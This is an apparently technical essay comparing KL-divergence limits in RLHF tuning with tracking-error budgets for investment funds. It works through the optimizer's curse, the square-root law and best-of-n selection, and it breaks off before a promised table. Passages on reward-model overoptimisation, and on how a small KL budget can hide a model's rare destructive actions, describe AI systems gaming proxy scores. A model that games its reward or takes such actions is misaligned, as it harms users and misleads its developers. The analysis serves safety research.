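# How far a tuned policy should stray from its reference: lessons from tracking-error budgets in portfolio management

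## Benchmarks, reference models and noisy scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers people prefer. Developers build a scoring program that predicts which answers people would favour, then adjust the model until its answers score higher. Because the predictions contain errors, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse if the adjustment goes too far. Developers therefore usually limit or penalise the tuned model's drift from the model they started with. Their usual measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

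Investment funds have faced a similar problem for decades. A fund manager acts on forecasts of returns, which also contain errors, and the fund's owner commonly limits how far the manager may stray from a published portfolio called the benchmark. This limit is called a tracking-error budget. Some of what owners and managers have learned from setting, enforcing and arguing about these limits may help in deciding how far a tuned model should drift from its reference.

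### The fund

The fund's owner, such as a government or a pension scheme, chooses the benchmark and measures the fund against it. The manager forecasts returns and holds more of some securities than the benchmark does and less of others. The fund's active position $x$ is its holdings minus the benchmark's. Tracking error $\tau$ is the annual standard deviation of the difference between the fund's return and the benchmark's.

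Norway's Ministry of Finance caps the expected tracking error of the country's sovereign wealth fund at 1.25 percentage points. NBIM, the arm of the Norwegian central bank that runs the fund, explains in *Risk management* that the fund's return should therefore differ from the benchmark's by more than 1.25 points in only one year out of three. This fraction comes from the bell curve, on which about a third of outcomes lie more than one standard deviation from the average. On 30 June 2026 the fund's expected tracking error was 0.3 points. NBIM estimates this figure in advance with a statistical model of past price movements, which makes it an *ex-ante* tracking error. Investors calculate the *ex-post* figure afterwards from actual returns.

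A fund with three stocks is enough to show the calculation.

| Stock | Benchmark | Fund | Active position | Forecast return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | +10% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 25% | −5% | 5% |
| C | 20% | 15% | −5% | 4% |

Suppose each stock's return has a standard deviation of 30% a year and each pair of stocks has a correlation of 0.5. Each variance is then 0.30² = 0.09 and each covariance 0.5 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.045. Collect these numbers in a matrix $\Sigma$, and the square of the tracking error is

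$$\tau^2 = x^\top \Sigma x = \sum_i \sum_j x_i x_j \Sigma_{ij}.$$

The stocks' own variance terms add up to 0.09 × (0.10² + 0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.00135. The cross terms add up to −0.000675, because the extra holding of A and the missing holdings of B and C partly cancel when all three stocks move together. The total is 0.000675, and its square root, the tracking error, is 2.6% a year. The benchmark swings by about 25% a year, but the fund shares most of that movement, and tracking error excludes the shared part. Halving every active position would halve the tracking error to 1.3%. To meet a 2% cap, the manager would have to shrink the active positions to about 77% of their current size.

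The forecasts imply that these positions will earn 0.10 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.55 percentage points a year more than the benchmark. The information ratio (IR) is the average return above the benchmark divided by the tracking error. If the forecasts are right on average, the IR here is 0.55 / 2.6, or 0.21. Investors measure forecasting accuracy separately with the information coefficient (IC), the correlation between a manager's forecasts and the actual outcomes.

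An owner can penalise variance instead of setting a cap. The manager then maximises the forecast gain minus $\lambda\tau^2$, where $\lambda$ is the owner's risk aversion. A higher $\lambda$ leads to smaller active positions.

### The model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and so to every possible answer. Researchers call such a rule for choosing actions a policy. OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), described what became the standard way to tune such a policy.

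The developers first train the model to imitate answers that people have written as demonstrations. The result normally serves as the *reference policy*, from which they measure all later drift. Next, people compare answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict the verdicts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) did this with pairs of summaries. The reward model gives each summary a number, and the gap between two numbers determines the predicted chance that a person prefers the first: a gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 1 means 73%, a gap of 2 means 88%. Only gaps carry meaning, so the researchers had to pick a zero point, and chose the average score of the human-written reference summaries. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise

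$$\text{expected score} - \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\text{tuned policy} \,\|\, \text{reference policy}).$$

The KL coefficient $\beta$ is the penalty per unit of drift from the reference. KL measures that drift as the logarithm of the tuned policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference's, averaged over the answers the tuned policy gives.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The reference gives each a probability of 50%, and after tuning, A has 80% and B has 20%. The log-ratios are ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92, so KL = 0.8 × 0.47 + 0.2 × (−0.92) = 0.19. The unit is the *nat*, named after the natural logarithm. An answer that tuning makes *e* (about 2.72) times as likely has a log-ratio of one nat, or about 1.44 bits. A policy that always answers A would be ln 2 = 0.69 nats from this reference. If the reference had given A only 1%, the same policy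 would be 4.6 nats away. KL is therefore much larger when tuning makes a rare answer routine than when it favours a common one.

Now let A score 1 and B score 0, with $\beta$ = 1. The untuned reference earns 0.50. The 80/20 policy earns 0.80 − 0.19 = 0.61. Always answering A earns 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, which is worse than not tuning. The best policy gives A a probability of about 73%. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the best policy gives A more than 99.9%.

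Swapping the two policies in the 80/20 example changes the KL from 0.19 nats to 0.22, so KL is not a distance in the mathematical sense. Practitioners still call it one, as Lambert explains in *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, and the log-ratios add up across them, so an average of 0.05 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 200 tokens. Developers often choose a target for the total and adjust $\beta$ to keep the policy near it, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes. That target, or a hard ceiling used instead, is the *KL budget*, written $\kappa$.

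*Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives two reasons for the KL term. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. In an early experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a model was tuned to continue stories in a positive tone, with no KL penalty. It produced strings such as "easily easily easily!" and jumbled word fragments, with an average score of about +8. Adding a bonus for variety changed the gibberish but did not remove it.

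Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use a KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), however, cites teams that drop the KL term when training models to reason, in one case with rule-based rewards. The paper objects to relying on KL because keeping a policy closer to its reference limits the damage from a bad score without improving the score. Similarly, a tracking-error limit does not improve a manager's forecasts.

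### Why the best-looking choice disappoints

The manager's forecast and the reward model's output are both *proxy scores*, measurable signals that stand in for something else. The forecast stands in for the fund's later return, and the reward model's output stands in for the *true reward*, what people actually want from an answer, which nobody can observe at the scale that training requires. Experimenters therefore often replace human judges with a larger "gold" reward model and train a smaller proxy on its labels, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes. The difference between an estimate and the true value is *estimation error*, and choosing by the estimate affects this error in a predictable way.

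Suppose a model writes ten answers, each truly worth 5 points, and a reward model scores them with independent errors whose standard deviation is 1 point. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 6.54, because the top-scoring answer is the one with the most favorable error. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and worked out how it grows with the number of options. When the options are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten.

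This holds even when the options are not equal. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Call the option with the highest estimate the pick, the option with the highest true value the best, and an option's estimate minus its true value its overstatement. The pick's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its overstatement is at least as large. If the estimates are unbiased, the best option's overstatement is zero on average, so the pick's average overstatement cannot be negative.

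The overstatement is smaller when the options really differ. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, it averages 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of their own table, which had originally given 0.22. It is also smaller when the options share errors, because an error that raises every score equally cannot change which option wins. Reward models make both shared and separate errors. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models the same way and found that their scores for the same answer typically differed with a standard deviation of about 2 on a scale of 1 to 20. Much of that variation came from offsets shared across answers. Measuring the gap between a good and a bad answer, instead of each score alone, reduced the average variance across the ten models from 4.22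 to 2.37 on chat questions and from 4.71 to 0.09 on reasoning questions.

The winner's curse also affects language models that improve themselves. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let models rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scored best on a small test. The final score overstated accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the test had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

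In the example with ten equal answers, the winner disappoints the developer but does no harm, because it is as good as any other. The true reward falls only if the score ranks worse options above better ones, which can happen when its errors are much larger for some options than for others. Banerjee and colleagues construct such a case with three options, where the worst one has by far the noisiest estimate. Optimising on the estimates left the policy worse than choosing at random in 39% of 1,000 simulated draws. Good average accuracy does not prevent this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that a reward model can fit the comparisons it was trained on while optimisation concentrates on answers where the model's errors are large.

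The same thing can happen to the three-stock fund. If the forecast for A is 3 points too high, the expected gain drops from 0.55 points to 0.25. The error is multiplied by the active position in A, which the manager made the largest because A's forecast was high.

*Overoptimisation* is the stage of tuning at which the proxy score still rises while the true reward falls. In *Over Optimization*, Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised model earns a higher score on new prompts as well as old ones, but the higher score no longer reflects progress toward the goal.

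### Counterparts

Put side by side, the two settings match up roughly as follows.

| In a fund | In tuning a model |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Reference policy |
| Active position $x$ | Tuned probabilities minus reference probabilities |
| Return forecast | Reward-model score |
| Return that follows | True reward |
| Tracking error $\tau$ | KL divergence |
| Tracking-error limit | KL budget $\kappa$ |
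| Risk aversion $\lambda$ | KL coefficient $\beta$ |

The row that pairs tracking error with KL is the loosest match. For small moves, KL behaves like a *squared* tracking error. In the two-answer example, moving A from 50% to 55% uses 0.005 nats and moving it to 60% uses 0.020, so doubling the shift roughly quadruples the KL. A deeper mismatch is that the matrix $\Sigma$ in the fund's formula records how risky the stocks are and how they move together, while KL depends only on the two policies' probabilities. A shift toward an answer that the reward model scores reliably therefore uses as much KL as an equal shift toward one it scores very unreliably.

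*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) comes closest to linking the two fields explicitly. It replaces the KL limit with the constraint $(\pi-\pi_0)^\top \Sigma\,(\pi-\pi_0) \le \varepsilon$, where $\pi$ is the tuned policy, $\pi_0$ the reference and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the errors in the score. It likens the resulting policy to the Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of investment return per unit of risk. The constraint has the same algebra as the three-stock calculation, but the paper does not mention tracking error, and its $\Sigma$ describes errors in the score, whereas the fund's covariance describes swings in the outcome. In finance, *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) adds a KL penalty to a trading objective to keep a learned portfolio near a simpler one.

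No published work seems to compare KL budgets with tracking-error limits and ask whether practices from one suit the other. The table is therefore an interpretation that needs testing at each step of setting a limit. A practice that works for funds is worth copying only if the reason it works also holds for a language model.

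## What a given distance from the reference can buy

A sensible limit on drift depends on how much each extra unit of drift can improve the expected result. The best achievable result has an exact solution for both funds and models. A fund's best expected gain is proportional to its tracking error, while a tuned model's best expected score typically grows in proportion to the square root of its KL divergence.

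### The best active position

Given a list of forecast returns $\mu$, the manager wants the active position $x$ with the largest forecast gain $\mu^\top x$ whose tracking error stays within a cap $\tau$. *Robust Asset Allocation for Robo-Advisors* (Bourgeron, Lezmi and Roncalli, 2018) solves the same problem for a whole portfolio with a cap on its volatility, and the same steps work for active positions.

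Start with the penalised version, in which the manager maximises $\mu^\top x - \lambda x^\top \Sigma x$. At the best position, holding slightly more of any stock adds as much to the penalty as to the forecast gain. This requires $\mu = 2\lambda\Sigma x$, so $x = \frac{1}{2\lambda}\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Risk aversion $\lambda$ affects only the size of the position, while the forecasts and covariances determine its proportions. Choosing $\lambda$ so that the tracking error equals the cap gives

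$$x^* = \tau\,\frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mu}{\sqrt{\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu}}, \qquad \mu^\top x^* = \tau\sqrt{\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu} = \text{IR} \times \tau.$$

The square root is the highest information ratio that any position can reach on these forecasts.

A fully invested fund can buy one stock only by selling another, so its active positions add up to zero. The formula still works if the manager first subtracts a suitable constant from every forecast. In the three-stock fund that constant is the average forecast, 6.33%, which leaves +3.67 points for A, −1.33 for B and −2.33 for C. The stocks have equal variances and correlations, so the best active positions are proportional to these numbers. At the fund's tracking error of 2.6% they are +9.9%, −3.6% and −6.3%, and their forecast gain is 0.56 points a year. The manager's original positions of +10%, −5% and −5% were close to the best, with a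 forecast gain of 0.55 points.

If nothing else constrains the fund, doubling the cap doubles every position and the gain. *Introduction to Risk Parity and Budgeting* (Roncalli, 2014) works through an example with four assets. If the fund can sell short (sell borrowed securities), its IR is 1.13 at tracking errors of 1%, 5%, 10% and 35%, but at 35% it holds 244% of its value in one asset and −158% in another. If no holding can fall below zero, the IR is still 1.13 at 5% but drops to 0.81 at 10%. The largest tracking error such a fund can reach is 25%, with everything in a single asset. There the IR is 0.13 and the expected gain is 3.2%, down from 8.1% at a tracking error of 10%. Because the expected gain is lower there, a manager under a cap would never go that far, but a manager told to hit a target of 25% would have to.

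### The best mix of answers

Write $r(y)$ for the score of an answer $y$. The policy that maximises the expected score minus $\beta$ times the KL is the reference, reweighted by an exponential of the score:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the result with little more than algebra. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this for the score in the objective gives, for any policy $\pi$,

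$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The KL on the right is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so no other policy does as well as $\pi^*$. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) uses the same identity to measure how far a partly trained policy falls short of the optimum.

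In the earlier two-answer example with $\beta$ = 1, the exponential weights A and B in the ratio $e$ to 1, so the best policy gives A a probability of 73%. Its penalised score is $\log(0.5e + 0.5) = 0.620$. The 80/20 policy is 0.013 nats from this optimum and scores 0.013 less.

A cap on KL leads to the same family of policies. The developer picks the $\beta$ at which the reweighted policy's KL equals the budget $\kappa$, just as the manager picks the $\lambda$ that makes the tracking error equal the cap.

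### The square-root law

Most prompts have many more than two possible answers. Suppose the scores of the reference's answers follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Reweighting adds $s/\beta$ to the exponent of the curve at each score $s$, and completing the square gives

$$-\frac{(s-m)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{s}{\beta} = -\frac{(s - m - \sigma^2/\beta)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}.$$

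This is the same bell curve, moved up by $\sigma^2/\beta$. Two bell curves of equal width whose means differ by $\delta$ have a KL of $\delta^2/2\sigma^2$. Therefore

$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}, \qquad \text{proxy gain} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta} = \sigma\sqrt{2\kappa}.$$

A KL budget of 2 nats allows the average to rise by 2 standard deviations, while a rise of 4 standard deviations takes 8 nats. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) includes a proof that no other distribution reaches the same average with less KL.

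The coefficient $\beta$ also equals the marginal gain in score per nat of KL. With $\sigma$ = 1, that gain is 0.5 per nat when the policy is 2 nats from the reference, and 0.25 per nat at 8 nats.

The law still holds as a ceiling when scores do not follow a bell curve, provided they are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are no fatter than those of a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give a short proof in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. The penalised score of any policy is at most $\beta\log Z$, which for sub-Gaussian scores is at most $m + \sigma^2/2\beta$. A policy within the budget therefore gains at most $\beta\kappa + \sigma^2/2\beta$ for every $\beta$. This bound is smallest at $\beta = \sigma/\sqrt{2\kappa}$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\kappa}$. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) subtracts the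 KL penalty from this ceiling, and the difference peaks at a KL of $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$, as in the bell-curve case.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, points out that no training algorithm can exceed the ceiling. Raising it would require a reference that produces excellent answers more often, so that its scores have a fatter upper tail. For scores between 0 and a maximum $R$, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, give the ceiling as $R\sqrt{\kappa/2}$. In the two-answer example, always answering A uses 0.69 nats and gains 0.50, against a ceiling of 0.59. A larger budget would not help there, because the policy has no better answer to move to.

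### Picking the best of *n* answers

Developers can also raise scores without training. They let the reference model write $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-$n$. Its KL from the reference has a simple formula:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The formula comes from ranking the reference's possible answers from worst (0) to best (1). A single answer is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, so its density is 1. The best of $n$ answers has density $nu^{n-1}$ at rank $u$, so selection makes an answer of that rank more likely by a factor of $nu^{n-1}$. KL is the average logarithm of this factor for the best of $n$, $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. The average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$, which gives $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

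For $n$ = 16, the KL divergence is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 16 lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Exponential reweighting with the same KL would reach 1.92, so picking the best of $n$ answers comes close to the ceiling despite being very simple. But it needs far more answers at larger distances, about 19 for two nats and about 8,100 for eight.

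The formula is exact if every answer has its own score and the scores vary continuously. Otherwise it is an upper bound, as *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proved for a finite set of answers. Mroueh extended the proof to cases where several answers share a score. The bound can be far above the true distance. If the reference gives only two answers, with equal probability, the best of 16 is almost always the higher-scoring one. The policy is then about 0.69 nats from the reference, but the formula gives 1.8.

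Reinforcement learning typically improves the score much less per nat of KL. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimised the same reward models by both methods and found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL both to improve the score and to overoptimise it. They conclude that KL is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. One reason is that training can alter the policy in ways unrelated to the score, such as a habitual opening phrase. If the reference opens 10% of its answers with "Certainly" and the tuned model opens all of them that way, the habit alone adds 2.3 nats. A KL budget therefore limits how much the score can improve, but using the whole budget does not guarantee that improvement.

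### What noise does to the gain

So far the gain is only a gain in the proxy score. Suppose that, across the reference's answers, the proxy score and the true reward follow a joint bell curve with correlation $\rho$. An answer one standard deviation above average on the proxy is then, on average, $\rho$ standard deviations above average in truth. Reweighting makes high-scoring answers more common, but it does not favour good answers over bad ones with the same score. The true reward therefore rises by

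$$\text{true gain} = \rho\,\sigma_{\text{true}}\sqrt{2\kappa},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ is the true reward's standard deviation. The correlation $\rho$ is the counterpart of the fund manager's information coefficient. With $\rho$ = 0.6 and a budget of 2 nats, the proxy rises by 2 standard deviations and the true reward by 1.2. Raising the budget to 8 nats only doubles both.

| KL budget $\kappa$ (nats) | $\beta$, in proxy standard deviations | Proxy gain (standard deviations) | True gain at $\rho$ = 0.6 (standard deviations) | Best-of-$n$ with the same KL |
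|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.6 | 3 to 4 answers |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.2 | about 19 |
| 4.5 | 0.33 | 3 | 1.8 | about 240 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 4 | 2.4 | about 8,100 |

Measuring gains in standard deviations understates how far the true gain falls short of the proxy gain, because noise also widens the spread of the proxy score. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 point. If their correlation is 0.6, the proxy has a standard deviation of 1.67 points. At 2 nats the score rises by 3.3 points and the true reward by 1.2. Gao and colleagues give the general rule that each extra point of proxy score brings a true gain equal to the true reward's share of the proxy's variance. That share is $\rho^2$, here 36%, so the score overstates the real improvement almost threefold.

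Forecasting errors affect the fund in the same way. Even with the forecast for A 3 points too high, doubling the fund's original positions would raise the expected gain from 0.25 points to 0.50. If the errors were bad enough that the positions lost money on average, any distance from the benchmark would be too much. Neither case has an intermediate distance that is best.

### When a best distance exists

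Well-behaved noise is therefore a reason to expect less from tuning, but not a reason to stop early. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that this holds beyond bell curves. If the true reward has no upper bound, the error is independent of it, and neither has heavy tails, then the true reward grows without limit as $\beta$ falls towards zero. Real reward models probably violate the independence condition, as the paper acknowledges. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the true reward, as measured by a gold reward model, eventually fell, so they concluded that independent, bell-shaped noise could not be the whole explanation.

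A best distance exists if deviation is harmful in itself. For a fund it clearly is, since the owner dislikes large swings relative to the benchmark and trading costs money. If that harm is $\lambda\tau^2$, the best tracking error is $\text{IR}/(2\lambda)$. The three-stock fund's tracking error of 2.6% therefore implies a $\lambda$ of about 4.1, with returns written as fractions. Drift is less obviously harmful in itself for a language model. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* treats a limit on KL as a safeguard for the model's core capabilities. If drift does erode them, $\beta$ can represent a real loss per unit of KL. If it does not, the penalty only protects against a misleading score, and its best size depends on how the score goes wrong.

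A best distance also exists if the score becomes less reliable farther from the reference. Suppose that, on top of ordinary noise, the policy loses 0.3 standard deviations of true reward per nat because tuning finds answers that the reward model overrates. With $\rho$ = 0.6, the true gain is $0.6\sqrt{2\kappa} - 0.3\kappa$, which peaks at 0.6 at 2 nats and falls back to zero at 8. The proxy score still rises by 2 standard deviations at 2 nats and 4 at 8, exactly as it would with only ordinary noise, so the developer cannot tell from the score alone which of these situations applies.

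Mroueh derives an upper bound on the true reward with the same two parts, a square-root gain minus a loss proportional to KL. The loss term uses the KL of the policy that tuning on the true reward would have produced at the same $\beta$. The result assumes that the proxy's overestimate grows with distance, so it explains how the true reward could decline but is not evidence that it will.

Heavy-tailed errors can do damage even at small distances, because a few wildly overrated answers can raise the average score while barely increasing KL.

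Limited data, by itself, leads to a plateau. Aouad and colleagues model each possible answer as having an independent true reward, and $M$ pairwise comparisons as the only source of information about it. Those comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and even perfect knowledge of them could do no better than pick the best one. The true gain is therefore at most

$$\sigma_{\text{true}}\sqrt{2\min\{\kappa,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

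where $p$ is the chance that a given answer suits a given prompt. If every answer suits every prompt, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations and 300,000 allow 5.2. Five hundred times as much data thus raises the ceiling by little more than a third. The independence assumption is harsh, because a real reward model learns patterns that carry over to answers nobody compared.

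The paper's experiments nevertheless show similarly slow growth. A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models were trained on the labels. The researchers then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 sampled answers per prompt, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for $M$. A curve in plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%. The results therefore support logarithmic growth more strongly than the exact square root. The researchers only selected and reweighted sampled answers and did not train a policy.

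### Reading the choices backwards

We can also invert both formulas for the optimum to find the beliefs that would justify a position or a policy that someone has chosen deliberately.

In finance these beliefs are called implied returns. An investor who maximises expected return minus $\lambda$ times variance holds a portfolio $w$ that satisfies $\mu = 2\lambda\Sigma w$, where $\mu$ now means expected returns above cash. Holding $w$ therefore amounts to forecasting those returns. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* argues that this is true even of investors who follow a rule of thumb and make no forecasts.

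If investors expect the three-stock benchmark of 50% A, 30% B and 20% C to beat cash by 5% a year, the formula gives implied returns of 5.4% for A, 4.7% for B and 4.3% for C. In one of Roncalli's examples, an investor with half the portfolio in one asset implicitly expects it to beat cash by 5.1%, while an investor with 90% in the same asset expects 7.4%. Even an asset the investor does not own has an implied return, because it moves with the assets the investor owns.

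If the benchmark $b$ is already the right portfolio for its implied returns, only disagreement with those returns justifies an active position. Subtracting $2\lambda\Sigma b$ from both sides of $\mu = 2\lambda\Sigma(b + x)$ gives

$$\mu - \mu_{\text{implied}} = 2\lambda\Sigma x.$$

On this view, the benchmark already reflects the manager's forecasts of 5.4% for A and 4.3% for C, so the higher forecast for A is not in itself a reason to buy it.

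The same calculation can show when a manager's positions don't match their forecasts. With $\lambda$ = 4.1, active positions of +10%, −5% and −5% imply that A will do 3.7 points better than average and that B and C will each do 1.8 points worse. But the manager in the example forecast 5% for B and 4% for C. If those forecasts were treated as the manager's disagreement with the reference, the manager would have cut C by more than B.

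For a language model, the rearranged formula for the best policy gives an *implicit reward*:

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

The constant drops out when one compares two answers to the same prompt. Dymetman notes that Rafailov and colleagues (2023) based a training method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the exponential formula. DPO calculates each answer's implicit reward from the policy, without first training a reward model, and uses the gap between two answers' rewards to predict which one people prefer. Training adjusts the policy until the predictions fit the recorded preferences.

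In the two-answer example with $\beta$ = 1, the 80/20 policy has implicit rewards of 0.47 for A and −0.92 for B. The gap of 1.39 implies that people prefer A 80% of the time. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the same policy has a gap of 0.139, which implies that they prefer A 53% of the time. A policy's implicit rewards therefore can't be computed without specifying $\beta$, just as a portfolio's implied returns can't be computed without specifying $\lambda$.

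DPO skips the reward model, but errors in the preference data still affect it. Aouad and colleagues cite experiments in which DPO policies also improved and then got worse as they moved away from the reference.

### Where the match fails

The resemblance between KL and a squared tracking error for small changes has a precise form. Let $x_i$ be the tuned probability of answer $i$ minus its reference probability. Then

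$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \sum_i \frac{x_i^2}{2\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)}.$$

This is the squared tracking error in an imaginary market where each answer $i$ is a stock with variance $1/(2\pi_{\text{ref}}(i))$, uncorrelated with the others. Unlike the fund's $\Sigma$, these variances are not based on data about outcomes.

As a result, KL can be large when little of importance has changed. Replacing a phrase with a synonym can add a lot of KL, as with "Certainly", whereas replacing a stock in a fund with another that moves almost identically adds hardly any tracking error.

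The distance can also be small when something important has changed. Gao and colleagues warn that tiny, well-aimed changes could substantially alter a model's behaviour within a small KL budget. Suppose the reference takes some destructive action once in a million tasks, and tuning raises the rate to once in a thousand. This change adds only 0.006 nats of KL divergence. Even if each such action lowered true reward by 100 standard deviations, the average would fall by just 0.1 standard deviations, which a gain of 1.2 elsewhere would easily hide.

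Tracking error can miss rare disasters too, since it is estimated from past prices that may not include one. But if the fund has not borrowed, putting an extra 10% of it in A can lose at most that 10%. A limit on KL does not cap the damage from a single answer in this way.

A fund can also buy stocks outside its benchmark. In the three-stock example, moving 5% of the fund from A into a new stock with the same volatility and correlations adds as much tracking error as moving it from A to B. KL, however, becomes infinite if the tuned policy uses an answer to which the reference gives zero probability. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) makes the related point that a method aiming for an exponential reweighting of a frozen reference can preserve or reweight the kinds of behaviour already in the reference, but cannot add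 new ones. Language models usually give every string of text some tiny probability, so in practice the KL is very large rather than infinite. Training a model to nearly always give an answer that had a probability of one in a billion uses 20.7 nats. A tight KL budget therefore limits what the model can learn to do, while a tight tracking-error limit mostly restricts how much of a new stock the fund can hold.

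The two settings also differ in what happens after a mistake. A manager with an IR of 0.21 has about a 58% chance of beating the benchmark in any one year and about an 86% chance over 25 years, assuming returns follow a bell curve and are independent from year to year. The owner can wait for good and bad years to average out, and can reduce the limit along the way. Ordinary variation in the quality of a deployed model's many results also averages out, but the harm from deleting a database or leaking a secret does not. Aouad and colleagues expect overoptimisation to get worse with long-running agents, and point to a 2026 model by Marklund and colleagues in which an agent that optimises over a large set of outcomes performs catastrophically with high probability. The square-root law describes average gains, so a developer cannot use it to work out how much drift is safe when one bad action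 can do lasting harm.

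## Choosing the reference and the measure of distance

The square-root law assumes a given reference model and uses KL to measure drift from it, but developers can choose both. Investors have long argued about the choice of benchmark, which corresponds to the reference model, because a manager who stays close to a poor benchmark ends up with a poor portfolio.

### Staying close to a poor benchmark

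In 1992 Roll studied managers who try to beat a benchmark with as little tracking error as possible. Palomba and Riccetti (2013), in *Asset Management with TEV and VaR Constraints*, restate and extend the result. The best active position depends on the forecasts, the covariances and the tracking error, but not on the benchmark, so the manager makes the same trades whatever the benchmark is. In the three-stock fund, with a tracking error of 2.6%, those trades are +9.9% in A, −3.6% in B and −6.3% in C, whether the benchmark weights are 50%, 30% and 20% or some other mix. If the benchmark has more variance than its expected return requires, the fund has the same amount of excess variance.

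Total risk usually rises too. The fund's variance is

$$\sigma_{\text{fund}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{bench}}^2 + \tau^2 + \frac{2\tau}{\text{IR}}\,(\mu_{\text{bench}} - \mu_{\min}),$$

where $\mu_{\min}$ is the forecast return of the lowest-risk mix of the same stocks. The last term is positive whenever the manager expects the benchmark to earn more than that mix. In the example the lowest-risk mix holds a third of each stock and has a forecast return of 6.3%, against 7.3% for the benchmark. The best active position raises the fund's volatility from 24.9% to 25.5%.

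Jorion (2003), in *Portfolio Optimization with Tracking-Error Constraints*, calls this arrangement seriously inefficient for the investor. Part of the manager's extra return is illusory, because the investor could get it by borrowing money to hold more of the benchmark. If the benchmark beats cash by 5% a year, borrowing 2.4% of the fund's value to buy more of the benchmark raises volatility to the same 25.5% as the manager's portfolio and earns an extra 0.12 percentage points, about a fifth of the manager's 0.56.

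Jorion's remedy relies on the fact that portfolios with the same tracking error form an ellipse when their expected return is plotted against their total variance. A manager who looks only at tracking error picks the ellipse's highest point, but the curve is often flat there, so accepting a slightly lower return can noticeably reduce total risk. Jorion would prefer owners to drop tracking-error optimisation and control total risk instead. For owners who keep the tracking-error limit, he recommends adding a cap on total volatility, for example at the benchmark's level.

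The cost of that cap depends on the benchmark. The table shows the results of applying Palomba and Riccetti's formulas to the same three stocks and forecasts, with a tracking-error limit of 2.6%.

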